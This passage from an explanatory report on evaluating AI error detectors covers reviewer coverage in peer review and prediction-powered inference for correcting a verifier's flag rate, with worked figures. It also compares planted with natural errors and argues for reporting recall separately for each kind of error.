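Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, applied a related method to reviews from a large machine learning conference and estimated that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the distinct issues that would eventually be raised if more reviewers were added. In their data, 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. The 6% may be too low because invalid criticisms inflate the total, and a language model judged that 18% of the concrete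 criticisms were clearly refuted by the papers under review. Many issues were also probably matters of opinion, so the estimate doesn't mean that a reviewer misses 94% of the errors.

### Correcting a verifier's error rate

A verifier can label thousands of answers cheaply, but the share it flags may differ from the share that is wrong. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects this with a smaller random sample that experts also label. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the method for AI judges. The estimated share of wrong answers is

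F + (E − A)

where F is the share that the verifier flags in the large set, E is the share that experts find wrong in the audit, and A is the share that the verifier flags in the audit.

Suppose a verifier flags 12% of 10,000 answers. In a random audit of 400 more answers from the same source, it flags 11%, but experts find that 18% are wrong. The corrected estimate is

12% + (18% − 11%) = 19%.

The experts' figure of 18% is already a fair estimate. PPI raises it by one point because the verifier's flag rate was slightly lower in the audit than elsewhere, which suggests that the audit happened to contain slightly fewer errors than usual.

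The uncertainty depends on how often the verifier and the experts disagree:

variance = F(1 − F)/n + (a + b − (a − b)²)/m

Here n is the size of the large set, m is the size of the audit, a is the share of audited answers that are wrong but passed, and b is the share that are correct but flagged. In the audit, the verifier flagged 44 answers and the experts found 72 wrong. Suppose 36 of the flagged answers were wrong. Then the verifier missed 36 errors and flagged eight correct answers, so a = 0.09 and b = 0.02. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 19% ± 3.2 points.

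The experts' labels alone would have given 18% ± 3.8 points. Without the verifier's 10,000 judgements, the experts would have had to label about 540 answers instead of 400 to get the narrower interval. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that such a correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

With a worse verifier, plain PPI can be less precise than using the experts' labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ uses E + λ(F − A), where the weight λ depends on how well the verifier's labels track the experts'. In this example the best weight is about 0.7, which gives 18.7%.

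An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the verifier's recall r and false-alarm rate f:

(F − f)/(r − f)

In the audit, r is 50% and f is 2.4%, so this gives about 20%, but with a margin of more than five points. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has the smaller variance when the samples are large.

PPI works only under certain conditions:

- **The audit must be random.** If the experts had labelled only flagged answers, they would have confirmed 36 of 44. Applying that share to the 12% would suggest an error rate of 9.8%, about half the corrected estimate.
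- **The verifier must work the same way throughout.** A new model, prompt or threshold requires a new audit.
- **The experts must be right.** If they find only 80% of the errors, the 18% in the audit should really be 22.5%.
- **The audit must be large enough.** *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 expert labels, because PPI can do worse than ordinary methods when there are very few. With 15 labels the margin in this example would still be nearly 20 points.

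The condition about experts is the hardest to meet. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a five-country study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. PPI would treat the clinicians as correct and lower the estimate to around 6%, which would be too low if the automated reviewer had found real errors that the clinicians missed.

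Experts can audit some groups of claims more heavily, such as causal claims, as long as each claim has a known chance of selection and they give more weight in the calculation to the groups they sampled less. *LUCID* (2026) extends this approach beyond facts to whether the steps in a model's reasoning are sound.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) plants errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. The best models may make too few natural errors to study. *OptArgus* (2026) collected natural errors from 13 models but left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because its 484 problems were too easy for them.

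An editor can also estimate how many errors reviewers missed by planting some errors before the review. Suppose the editor plants 20 errors in a report, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 errors that were already there. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, reviewers found 75% of the real errors too, so the report had 40 and they missed 10. If reviewers found only half of the real errors, the report had 60 and they missed 30.

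One direct comparison suggests that a model can score much higher on planted errors than on real ones. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections in a Japanese newspaper and planted similar errors in other articles by replacing words and numbers. GPT-5.4 had to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. Its F1 was 52.0% on the planted errors and 16.9% on 147 real ones.

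People, not language models, made these errors, and the real ones were probably harder to spot than average because the newspaper's editors had already missed them. Still, the planted errors made detection look much better than it was, even though they were modelled on the real ones. Some were easy to spot because they made the text absurd, such as one that gave a record human body weight as 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms.

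Other studies found planted errors more realistic. In *CORRECT* (2025), expert labellers could hardly distinguish planted failures in teams of AI agents from real ones. In *Aegis* (2025), the measured difference in meaning between planted agent failures and a set of real ones was 0.521, close to the 0.490 between two real sets. But errors can look alike to people and still differ in how easily a detector finds them. *HALLMARK* (2026) found no strong surface difference between planted and real false citations, but it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type and warns that this result does not show they are equivalent.

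The way researchers plant errors also affects the score. The filters in FLAWS, for example, made that test unusually hard. The number of errors in a text matters too. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the security flaws in C programs that had one flaw each, but only 46% in programs that had nine.

Telling a model how many errors to expect can raise its score without helping it find them. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that giving GPT-5.4 the correct number raised its score for counting errors from 0.58 to 0.99, while its score for identifying them stayed at 0.20.

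Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, use the term semi-natural for a middle approach. Researchers make the model more likely to err, for example by withholding a passage it needs, and let it produce its own errors. Farquhar and colleagues did this when they tested semantic entropy. The errors are genuine, but too many of them come from missing information.

Planted errors are an easy way to compare detectors and are also useful for checking whether reviewers are paying attention. Estimating how many errors a detector will miss in practice requires testing it on natural errors from a random audit.

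### Why each kind of error needs its own score

A single score doesn't show which errors a detector finds. Belikova and Rykov point out that labels such as "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated" put an invented detail and an invalid inference in the same category.

Suppose the detector from the first calculation, which caught 40 of 50 errors, performed like this:

| Kind of error | Number | Caught | Recall |
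|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Causal errors | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 50 | 40 | 80% |

On a text with 10 fabricated facts and 40 causal errors, the same detector would catch only about 35% of the 50 errors. A user who knew only the 80% figure would greatly overestimate how many errors it catches in this text.

It also helps to record whether each error was stable or, following Kim and colleagues, whether any rewording corrected it.

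Separate scores require more expert work. If an audit of 400 answers found only eight causal errors and the verifier had caught two, the verifier's estimated recall for causal errors would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 59%. Experts would have to audit many more causal claims to tell whether the verifier was useful for catching causal errors.
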